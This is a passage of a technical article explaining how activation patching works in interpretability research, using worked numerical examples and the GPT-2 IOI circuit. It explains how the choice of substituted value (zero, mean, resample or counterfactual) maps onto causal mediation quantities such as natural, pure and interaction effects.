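# Choosing the substituted values in activation patching: should they follow the mechanism or be arbitrary?

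## What is replaced in a patching experiment, and with what

Activation patching is used to find which internal parts of a neural network cause a given output. An experimenter runs the network on an input, overwrites the value that one part has computed, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how much the output changes. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Its logic comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for dividing an effect among the causal paths that produce it. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey of causal work on neural networks, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues trace the wide interest in such methods to a 2020 paper in which Vig and colleagues scored neurons and attention heads by their causal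 importance. Researchers also use the names causal tracing and interchange intervention for much the same procedure.

The experimenter has to choose the replacement value, which can be zero, an average, the value from another input, or a value worked out from a theory of what the overwritten part does. This choice can change the part's measured importance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of block removal in a vision network, lists the replacement value, the output metric, and the reference distribution among the choices that researchers often leave implicit.

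### A transformer and its attention heads

A language model of the transformer type receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token. The computation from text to logits is one forward pass. It begins with an embedding, a vector of numbers for each token, and goes on through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream. At any one position, the stream after layer $l$ is

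$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $a^{l}$ is the output of the attention block and $m^{l}$ that of the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to obtain the logits.

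This additive design makes patching easy. An experimenter can swap one term of the sum for another vector of the same size without changing the other terms in that layer. But later layers compute from the altered sum, so the change spreads through them to the output.

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own vector to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's computation in three steps. The head computes a value vector for each position $j$ from the stream at that position, $v_j = W_V x_j$. For each position $i$, it then forms a weighted sum of these vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Finally, it projects the sum back into the space of the residual stream, $h_i = W_O r_i$. The head calculates the weights $A_{ij}$, called the attention pattern, separately, by comparing a query vector at position $i$ with a key vector at each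 position $j$ and scaling the results so that they add up to 1. An experimenter can replace the whole output $h_i$, or replace only the pattern, which changes where the head takes information from but keeps the value vectors that determine what it carries.

### Indirect object identification

Much of the evidence about substituted values comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The correct continuation is "John", the indirect object, while "Mary", the subject, is a plausible wrong answer.

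Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object (the right name) minus the logit of the subject (the wrong name). Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

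A person could solve the task by listing the names, striking out any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 heads implement roughly this procedure. At the second "Mary", duplicate token heads attend to the first "Mary" and signal that the name is repeated. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this signal to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to the repeated name. Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output. The circuit also contains negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers, which do little of the copying until an experimenter knocks out the regular name movers. The backup heads matter whatever value is substituted, because they show that intervening on one head can change what other heads do.

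Researchers label heads by layer and index, counting from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer. It is one of the three name movers. The circuit is still a standard test case, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* to demonstrate ways that patching can fail.

### The steps of one experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know what head 9.9 contributes to the answer "John". The clean prompt is the sentence above. The contrast prompt changes one word, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to", where the right answer is "Mary".

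1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference, "John" minus "Mary".
2. Run the model on the contrast prompt and save the output of head 9.9 at the last position.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt again. At head 9.9, overwrite the output with the saved vector, and let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference and subtract it from the one in step 1.

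In the notation of Mueller and colleagues, with $m$ for the output metric, $x$ for the clean prompt, $z$ for the component and $\tilde z$ for the substituted value, the measured effect is

$$m(x) - m(x \mid do(z = \tilde z)).$$

The $do$ operator, from causal inference, means that the experimenter sets $z$ directly, regardless of what the earlier layers would have produced. A positive effect means that the head's ordinary output favoured the right answer more than the substituted value did. Repeating the steps for each of the 144 heads shows which heads matter.

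The choice of metric also affects the map. A component that raises the logits of "John" and "Mary" equally leaves the logit difference unchanged, so this metric suits an experiment about how the model picks between the two names. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because measuring probability can miss components that work against that answer. They divide each effect by the gap between the clean and contrast runs, so results typically fall between 0 and 1.

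Steps 1 to 4 write a contrast value into a clean run, which is called noising. Zhang and Nanda do the reverse, called denoising. They run the model on the contrast prompt and restore one component to its clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that noising tests whether a component's clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default and say it estimates a natural indirect effect, a quantity from causal mediation analysis.

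### The standard substituted values

Step 2 is where methods part ways. Let $z(x)$ be the value that a component takes on prompt $x$, let $x_c$ be the contrast prompt, and let $D$ be a reference set of prompts. The standard options are these:

| Name | Substituted value | What the experimenter must still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $\tilde z = 0$ | nothing |
| Mean ablation | $\tilde z = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[z(x')]$ | the reference set |
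| Resample ablation | $\tilde z = z(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$ | the reference set and the number of draws |
| Counterfactual ablation | $\tilde z = z(x_c)$ | the contrast prompt |
| Gaussian noise | $\tilde z = z(x + \varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ | the size of the noise and the tokens that receive it |

Zero ablation is appealing because it requires no further decision, but Wang and colleagues call zero "an arbitrary value". Later components may depend on a head's average output as a built-in offset, and zeroing the head removes this offset along with the information. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead.

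Replacing an activation with its mean over a reference set keeps whatever is constant across that set and removes whatever varies, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names instead of IOI prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a mean over those prompts would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. They also took a separate mean for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information.

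Resample ablation writes in a value that the component takes on some other input. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, judge it "probably the most principled" of the four options they list (all those in the table except counterfactual ablation). Its drawback is high variance. They drew values from 15 alternative prompts and still saw large differences between draws. The case for resample ablation is also limited because a value that is ordinary for the component may never occur alongside the rest of the clean run.

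Gaussian noise is added to the token embeddings, and the component takes whatever value the model computes from the noised input. Zhang and Nanda set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings and add it only to key tokens, such as the subject of a factual sentence. In causal tracing, the experimenter restores clean values to the noised run one at a time, so the noise disturbs the activations around the component under study.

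Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add to these the constant that damages performance least. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, computes this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

Counterfactual ablation depends on the contrast prompt to such a degree that, according to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, the contrast prompt "essentially defines the task". That study uses two kinds of contrast, one that swaps the symbol of the correct option and one that swaps its content. Heimersheim and Nanda give the reason with an example about the Colosseum. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" carries several pieces of information at once: the text is English, it is about a certain landmark, and it states a location. Values from an Italian version of the sentence reveal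 where the model represents the language, while values from "The Louvre is in" reveal where it handles the landmark. They also list contrasts for IOI. Adapted to the sentence about Mary and John, the main ones are:

| Names in the prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | nothing (clean) | |
| Mary and John … John | the answer is now "Mary", and it stands first instead of second | the identity and the position of the indirect object |
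| John and Mary … John | the answer is now "Mary", but still stands second | the identity of the indirect object, not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | no name occurs twice | components that respond to the repetition itself |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all names, and no name occurs twice | all components relevant to the task |

Patching a head that encodes only the position of the indirect object would have an effect in the second row's experiment but not in the third's. Both results would be correct, but a researcher who ran only one of the experiments could easily misread its result.

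### One head, four measured effects

The substituted values can differ widely even when we know exactly how the network works. For example, suppose a head produces a single number $z$ and the network outputs $\max(0, z - 1)$, so the head affects the output only when $z$ exceeds 1. On the clean prompt, $z$ is 4 and the output is 3. On the contrast prompt, $z$ is 3. Over a dataset of four prompts, $z$ takes the values 4, 3, 1 and 0.

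Zero ablation substitutes 0, which reduces the output to 0, so the effect is 3. Mean ablation substitutes the dataset average, 2, which gives an output of 1 and an effect of 2. Resample ablation substitutes 4, 3, 1 and 0 in turn, which gives outputs of 3, 2, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.25, so the effect is 1.75. Counterfactual ablation substitutes 3, which gives an output of 2 and an effect of 1. The head accounts for anywhere from a third of the output to all of it, depending on the method.

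The gap between 2 and 1.75 comes from the threshold. Mueller and colleagues treat resample ablation as mean ablation with a sample size of one. McGrath and colleagues argue that the two are quite different, because mean ablation inserts the average value, while resample ablation averages the effects of many values. The two methods agree when the output is linear; if it were $z - 1$ with no threshold, both would give 2. The effects of single draws also vary widely in the example (0, 1, 3 and 3), and McGrath and colleagues found this kind of variance in a real model.

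If we add 10 to every value of $z$ and leave the output function unchanged, the clean output becomes 13. The effect is still 2 under mean ablation and 1 under counterfactual ablation, but under zero ablation it rises from 3 to 13. The head still distinguishes between prompts as before. The extra 10 is an offset of the kind that worried Wang and colleagues, and zero ablation includes all of it in the head's measured effect.

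### Precision and recall

Mueller and colleagues sort interventions by what the substituted value depends on. They rate the interventions by precision, the share of identified components that are relevant to the phenomenon under study, and by recall, the share of relevant components that are identified.

Input-dependent interventions take the substituted value from a partner of the particular prompt, as counterfactual ablation does. In a subject-verb agreement task, for example, the clean prompt might be "The key" and its partner "The keys". The prompts differ only in grammatical number, so only components sensitive to number produce an effect. This gives the method high precision but low recall, since it misses components that the task needs but that behave alike on both prompts. The method also requires carefully built pairs, and it fits binary contrasts best because a property with many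 possible values has no single obvious partner prompt.

Class-dependent interventions produce a certain class of outputs by applying the same change to every input. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a learned mask that switches off parts of a language model to prevent toxic text. Such an intervention works on any input, but learning it requires labelled examples, and labels for properties such as bias or toxicity are error-prone. Mueller and colleagues do not rate this type of intervention for precision or recall.

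Some interventions, including zero, mean and resample ablation, depend on neither the input nor its class. They are meant to delete everything a component encodes, relevant or not, so they have high recall and low precision. For example, removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" may lower the probability of "is" after "The dog". The neuron then looks like part of the mechanism for verb agreement, though we learn nothing general about agreement from it.

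These ratings rest on reasoning about how the interventions work, and how strongly they hold depends on details that the classes don't specify. For example, the mean over three-name prompts that Wang and colleagues used belongs to the class that depends on neither input nor label. But they designed those prompts around the IOI task, and the mean preserves grammatical information that a mean over general text would blur.

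### Three ways to choose a value

The classification groups substituted values by what they depend on. Grouping them by what the experimenter must believe about the component to choose a value would produce different groups.

One can replace a head's activation with a constant unrelated to the network, usually zero but possibly another fixed vector. This requires no assumptions about the head, but the constant doesn't reflect how the head normally behaves.

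The substituted value can come from data, without a hypothesis about the mechanism. Mean ablation and resample ablation work this way, as does optimal ablation, which fits a constant to minimize the model's loss on a set of prompts. Counterfactual ablation also requires no hypothesis about how the head handles a property of the input, but whoever writes the contrast prompt must decide which property matters.

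An experimenter can also build the value from a claim about how the component works. For example, if name movers copy whatever name they attend to, a head that attends only to "John" should output the residual stream at "John" multiplied by the head's value and output matrices. Wang and colleagues computed such vectors for their three name movers and converted them directly into logits, without patching them into the running model. For each head, the name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching in such a vector would be an experiment with a hypothesis-based value. A hypothesis-based value can also come from data, if the experimenter uses the hypothesis to choose the data. Causal scrubbing, a method that Chan and colleagues published in 2022, takes its replacements from inputs that are equivalent according to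 the hypothesis being tested.

The word "arbitrary" covers two practices, writing in an unconnected constant and drawing from data at random, and an objection to one may not apply to the other. Wang and colleagues objected to zero and used a mean instead. The disagreement over hypothesis-based values is about what a researcher should assume before measuring. A value that follows from a claimed mechanism can isolate a single function of a head. It also tests the claim, because the claim predicts how the output should respond. But if the claim is wrong, the experiment may measure the response to a state that the head never produces. A value that assumes nothing about the mechanism avoids that error but mixes together everything the head does.

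In the small network above, a researcher might claim that $z$ counts the names in a prompt and set it to 2 to simulate removing two of the four names. The measured effect would be 2, the same as under mean ablation. But the two experiments would answer different questions, and only the simulation would depend on whether the head counts names.

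## What each choice measures in causal terms

Definitions from causal mediation analysis can distinguish two patching experiments even when both produce the same number. Epidemiologists developed much of this analysis for patients, whose internal state researchers cannot overwrite at will, so applying the definitions to networks takes some care.

### Direct and indirect effects

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland published the central definitions in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later adopted and renamed them. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the example of a drug that acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease, so aspirin intake is a mediator between the drug and recovery.

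Let $x$ stand for taking the drug and $x_c$ for not taking it. In a network, $x$ is the clean prompt and $x_c$ the contrast prompt. $M(x)$ is the value that the mediator takes under $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ is the outcome under $x$ when an experimenter sets the mediator to $m$. The undisturbed outcome is $Y(x) = Y(x, M(x))$. Pearl's four effects, which researchers usually average over many patients or prompts, are these:

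| Effect | Definition | In the drug example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $Y(x) - Y(x_c)$ | the effect of the drug, with aspirin use as it happens to be |
| Controlled direct, at level $m$ | $Y(x, m) - Y(x_c, m)$ | the effect of the drug if every patient takes the same dose $m$ of aspirin |
| Natural direct | $Y(x, M(x_c)) - Y(x_c)$ | the effect of the drug if each patient takes as much aspirin as without it |
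| Natural indirect | $Y(x_c, M(x)) - Y(x_c)$ | the effect of withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it |

The two direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment this patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. The controlled direct effect is positive when aspirin is fixed at any effective dose.

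Indirect effects have no controlled version. Holding the mediator constant blocks the path through it and leaves the direct path open. Isolating the indirect effect would require blocking the direct path, which has no variable to hold constant. Pearl's definition avoids this problem by keeping the input at $x_c$ and setting the mediator to the value it would have had under $x$.

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear model, but they may not in other models. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone, so both natural effects are zero even though the treatment works.

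Robins and Greenland defined a direct and an indirect effect that always sum to the total effect. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl's natural direct effect is their "pure" direct effect under a new name. Their total indirect effect is $Y(x) - Y(x, M(x_c))$. When we add the two, the term $Y(x, M(x_c))$ cancels, leaving the total effect. For the total indirect effect, we start with a treated patient and remove the aspirin use that the drug caused, while for Pearl's indirect effect, we start with an untreated patient and add it.

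Measuring a natural effect directly requires knowing what the same person would do both with and without treatment, which is rarely possible. Much of Pearl's paper therefore concerns the assumptions that let researchers use data from different people instead. Researchers studying a network don't need these assumptions, because they can run the same prompt through it any number of times with any intervention.

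### From substituted values to effects

Suppose that a network's output is $Y = m(1 + b)$, where $m$ is the value of one component and $b$ summarises everything else. On the clean prompt, $m = 3$ and $b = 2$, so the output is 9. On the contrast prompt, $m = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the output is 1. The total effect of the change of prompt is 8. Different substituted values give the following results:

| Value written into the component | Run | New output | Effect |
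|---|---|---|---|
| contrast value, 1 | clean | 3 | 6 |
| clean value, 3 | contrast | 3 | 2 |
| zero | clean | 0 | 9 |
| mean over the two prompts, 2 | clean | 6 | 3 |
| random draw from the two prompts, 3 or 1 | clean | 9 or 3 | 3 on average |

Counterfactual ablation of the clean run (noising) gives 6, which is Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect. Restoring the clean value in the contrast run (denoising) gives 2, which is Pearl's natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and call the first quantity the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the second the pure indirect effect (PIE), so Pearl's NIE is their PIE. From here on, "NIE" has their meaning.

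If an experimenter sets the component to a constant $m$, the measured effect is $Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, m)$. To compare it with the NIE, we can add and subtract the output under the contrast value:

$$Y(x) - Y(x, m) = \underbrace{Y(x) - Y(x, M(x_c))}_{\text{NIE}} + \underbrace{Y(x, M(x_c)) - Y(x, m)}_{\text{contrast value against constant}}.$$

For zero ablation in the example, this is $6 + 3 = 9$. The result exceeds the total effect because zeroing also removes the 3 that the component contributes on the contrast prompt. That contribution is unrelated to the difference between the prompts.

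The second term vanishes in general only if $m$ is the value that the component takes on the contrast prompt. The experimenter's reason for choosing $m$ doesn't matter, so a constant of 1 would reproduce the NIE exactly whether it came from a theory of the component or from a guess. Patching in a hypothesis-based value therefore measures a natural effect if the hypothesis correctly predicts what the component would output on some real contrast prompt. If the prediction is wrong, the experiment still measures the effect of an intervention, but not a share of the effect of changing the prompt.

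Zero ablation and controlled direct effects both involve a constant, but ablation changes the mediator while the input stays fixed, and a controlled direct effect changes the input while the mediator stays fixed. In the example, the controlled direct effect at $m = 0$ is 0, because the output is 0 on both prompts. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't recover the indirect effect. The difference is 8 with the component held at 0, 6 with it held at 1, and 2 with it held at 3. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that this difference has no meaningful causal interpretation when exposure and mediator interact.

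*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out VanderWeele's division of a total effect into four parts, two of which depend on an arbitrary constant $m^*$, a freely chosen level of the mediator. With $m^* = 0$, the total of 8 in the example consists of a controlled direct effect of 0, a "reference interaction" of 2, a "mediated interaction" of 4, and a PIE of 2. With $m^* = 1$, the first two parts become 2 and 0, and the others stay the same. So the choice of $m^*$ affects how we divide the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the mediator's response to the prompt. It doesn't change the mediated part, which patching experiments are usually meant to measure.

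Pearl gives a related warning about setting variables to zero. To learn how a drug would perform without causing headaches, its manufacturer would need to block only the drug's effect on headaches. Setting "headache" to zero would also remove headaches that patients get for other reasons. Pearl concludes that assigning values to variables is less fundamental to causation than selecting the inputs that drive them. Counterfactual ablation comes close to this kind of intervention because it changes the input that one component responds to.

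Interpretability researchers use the terms of mediation analysis more loosely. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect for any alternate value of the mediator, including means and zero. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Their paper, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, uses "total effect" for a component's effect on the output along all later paths. In mediation analysis, the term refers to the prompt's effect on the output.

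The mean is a borderline case because it is a constant that often no prompt produces. For this reason, Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold that the mean ablation used by Wang and colleagues does not define a PIE. Yet researchers still describe means in terms of mediation. For example, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) studies tasks that a language model infers from examples in its prompt, such as giving antonyms. The clean prompts contain correct pairs, such as "Hot" and "Cold", while the corrupted prompts pair unrelated words. The study replaces each head's activation in a corrupted run with its mean over clean runs, and calls the resulting increase in the right answer's probability a "causal indirect effect".

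The name is accurate if the output is linear in the component's value, because the result is then an average of natural effects. The function $m(1 + b)$ is linear in $m$, so the mean and the random draws both give 3 in the table.

Gaussian noise fits the definitions more easily. The noised prompt serves as the contrast, so patching measures a natural effect relative to an input that no text could produce.

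### Random draws

Each draw in resample ablation is a counterfactual ablation with a randomly chosen contrast prompt. The average result is $Y(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}[Y(x, M(x'))]$, the mean natural indirect effect over the reference set, so its meaning depends on which prompts are in that set. Lieberum and colleagues drew prompts from the same distribution as the original but with a different correct answer, so every contrast changes the answer, but each also changes the question.

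Epidemiologists also work with randomly drawn mediator values. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes a standardised direct effect, in which the mediator takes a random value from a distribution the researcher chooses. Under certain conditions, the natural direct effect is the special case in which the chosen distribution is the mediator's distribution at the baseline treatment. Randomised interventional effects extend the idea to indirect paths by comparing the outcome when each treated patient's mediator value is drawn from the treated group with the outcome when it is drawn from the untreated group.

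Resample ablation shares the second half of this comparison, but in the first half it leaves the component with its own value for the prompt instead of a random value from the clean prompts. This matters whenever the component's value and the rest of the network vary together. With the two prompts of the example as the reference set, the average undisturbed output is $(9 + 1)/2 = 5$. With random draws from that set, the average is 6 on the clean prompt and 2 on the contrast prompt, or 4 overall. Resample ablation therefore gives an effect of 1, although the component takes the same values equally often before and after. An interventional effect that compares two draws from this one distribution would be 0. The difference arises because $m$ and $b$ are high on the same prompt, and random draws remove that correlation.

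Pearl's conditions specify when a value drawn from a distribution can replace a matched one. Among otherwise similar individuals, the mediator's value must be independent of how the outcome would respond to the mediator. In a network, the prompt determines both, so we can't assume this independence. Epidemiologists use random draws because they cannot observe the same person both with and without treatment. Interpretability researchers can observe both cases, but use random draws to remove everything that varies across the reference set.

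### Attention heads as mediators

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to language models in a study of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a small version of GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. If the sentence begins with "The man" instead, the ratio is 13.1. Vig and colleagues measured effects as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect here is $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. They used such sentences to study individual neurons.

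For attention heads, they used two collections of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" suits the nurse and "was screaming" suits the farmer. The contrast prompt changes "she" to "he". To measure a head's indirect effect, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the head's attention weights at the pronoun with those from the contrast sentence. This changed how much information the head drew from each token and nothing else within the head. Since the sentences differ in a single word, each weight in one had an obvious counterpart in the other.

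The effects were concentrated in the middle layers. A set of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as all 144 together.

Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects of the top heads roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them in such a nonlinear model. They showed that the effects add up if

$$Y(x) - Y(x, M(x_c)) = Y(x_c, M(x)) - Y(x_c).$$

This is a no-interaction assumption, meaning that a change in the mediator has the same effect whichever sentence the model is processing. In the terms used above, NIE equals PIE. They checked it by plotting one side against the other for every head and every example in one of the collections. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an $R^2$ of 0.78, so the assumption held well on average but left about a fifth of the variation unexplained. The check covers attention weights and a one-word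 change to the prompt, which is a milder intervention than zeroing a head or replacing every name.

### The interaction inside a patching effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined what happens when the assumption fails. A single component requires four forward passes: the clean run, the contrast run, and the two mixed runs. The difference between the noising effect and the denoising effect is

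$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x_c)) - Y(x_c, M(x)) + Y(x_c).$$

So $\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$. The interaction effect INT measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the example, it is $9 - 3 - 3 + 1 = 4$, which is the difference between the NIE of 6 and the PIE of 2. The pure direct effect is $3 - 1 = 2$, and the total effect is the sum of the pure direct effect, the PIE and INT, $2 + 2 + 4 = 8$.

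The identity is algebra and would hold in any system. It matters for transformers because the residual stream carries earlier information past every component. When the component is an attention head, the stream also carries the output of the other heads in that layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the bypass. In a noised run, the patched component carries contrast information while the bypass still carries clean information. In a denoised run, the reverse is true. Later layers combine the component's output with the bypass nonlinearly, so the component's contribution can differ between the two runs.

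Lieberum and colleagues had found a similar puzzle in Chinchilla. The two components with the largest direct contributions to the answer had much smaller effects when patched. They considered unintended effects of mixing activations from two prompts as one possible explanation, but did not test it.

How large can INT become? Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass. Let $\Psi(u)$ be the output metric as a function of the residual stream $u$ just after the component has written to it. The four runs put the stream at the corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$:

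$$u(s, t) = u_c + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B, \qquad s, t \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $u_c$ is the stream in the contrast run. The PIE is the change in $\Psi$ along the side where $t = 0$, as $s$ goes from 0 to 1. The NIE is the change along the opposite side, where $t = 1$. They differ only if the slope of $\Psi$ in the direction $\delta_M$ changes between the two sides. The matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla^2 \Psi$, describes how fast slopes change, so integrating it over the parallelogram gives the interaction:

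$$\text{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \delta_M^\top\, \nabla^2\Psi(u(s,t))\, \delta_B \; ds\, dt.$$

It follows that

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|,$$

where the maximum is over the parallelogram. The bound is the product of the two distances and the largest curvature. If $m$ and $b$ occupy separate coordinates of the stream in the worked example, both distances are 2 and the curvature is 1, so the bound is 4 and INT reaches it. INT is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unaffected. It is also zero if their contributions to the output simply add up.

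The theorem covers values from a real contrast prompt. A constant has no contrast run, so INT is undefined, but the effect of patching in a constant still depends on the rest of the network. Moving $m$ from 3 to 0 lowers the output by 9 when $b$ is 2 and by 3 when $b$ is 0. An experimenter who zeroes the component only on clean prompts would measure the drop of 9 but couldn't tell that it depends on $b$. With counterfactual ablation, the experimenter can also patch in the other direction and measure that dependence.

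### How far the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged each attention head's NIE and PIE over many prompts and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means noising and denoising rank the heads in the same order.

| Task | Contrast prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
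| IOI | names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | gendered word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence about an event that lasted from one year to another, and the second year must be later than the first. The correlations are highest where the two prompts are most alike, as the bound predicts. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the best comparison is between the two versions of IOI in GPT-2 small, where only the contrast prompt changes and the correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509. Rank correlations weight every head equally, so some of the disagreement may come from heads whose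 effects are close to zero. But heads with large effects also change rank, as the individual results below show.

In a second experiment, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the role of distance directly. For six heads of the IOI circuit, they moved the substituted value in steps from the head's clean value to its contrast value. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, and its sign depended on the head (negative for name mover 9.9, positive for S-inhibition head 8.6). This supports the bound along the line between two values that the head really takes, but we can't infer from it what happens at zero or another constant, which may lie far from that line.

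INT is mostly absent from transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short, human-written programs into transformer weights. Researchers use these models to test interpretability methods against a known mechanism. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in 129 such programs. In 99 of them, it was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. INT is so rare because Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the contrast prompt changes, for example by comparing two counts. A method that confuses NIE with PIE could therefore pass most tests on compiled programs and still give misleading results on a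 trained model.

### Why PIE is no replacement

If INT distorts the NIE, it might seem better to rank components by PIE, which isolates what travels through the component alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this leads to other errors. They used 1,000 IOI prompts, each with a contrast prompt of three unrelated names. These are the results for four heads, in units of logit difference, with ranks among all 144 heads in parentheses:

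| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.58 (1) | +0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | induction | +0.02 (19) | +1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

Head 5.5 is an induction head, one of several that help detect the repeated name by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token. Nine of the circuit's 26 heads detect repetition or prepare for it. Ranking heads by NIE puts all nine in the top 26, while the top 26 by PIE includes only 5.5, in 19th place.

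The contrast prompt explains the failure. Suppose the clean sentence is about Mary and John, and the contrast sentence is about Alice, Bob and Charlie. A name mover's clean output contains "John", so restoring it in the contrast run raises the logit of "John" directly. An S-inhibition head only reduces later heads' attention to one of the names, so restoring its output achieves little when neither Mary nor John is in the sentence. Like the proteins in Pearl and Mackenzie's example, the head has no effect on its own, but the mechanism does not work without it.

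The NIE fails in the opposite case. Head 9.9 has by far the highest PIE but ranks 12th by NIE, because its contribution shrinks when the other heads also receive the clean prompt. Some backup heads fall much further in rank. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of PIE is greater than its mean.

In epidemiology, *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) argued that this kind of interaction can carry clinical information of its own and should not be treated as a statistical nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of INT and recommend reporting it, because its sign and size help distinguish a head that duplicates others from one that depends on them.

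Choosing a closer contrast prompt to make INT small also has a drawback. When the contrast only swaps the two names, the NIE and PIE rankings are nearly the same, but neither identifies the induction heads. Both prompts then contain a repeated name, so much of what these heads compute is the same on both, and patching does not change it. Head 5.5, which ranks second by NIE when the contrast prompt uses unrelated names, drops out of the top 26.

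## Which value stands for the absence of a component

A contrast prompt shows only what a component does differently on the two prompts. Researchers often want to know how the network would perform without the component at all. But later layers in a trained network always receive some vector from it, so the experimenter has to decide which vector stands for the component's absence.

### Zero, the mean, and a value from another input

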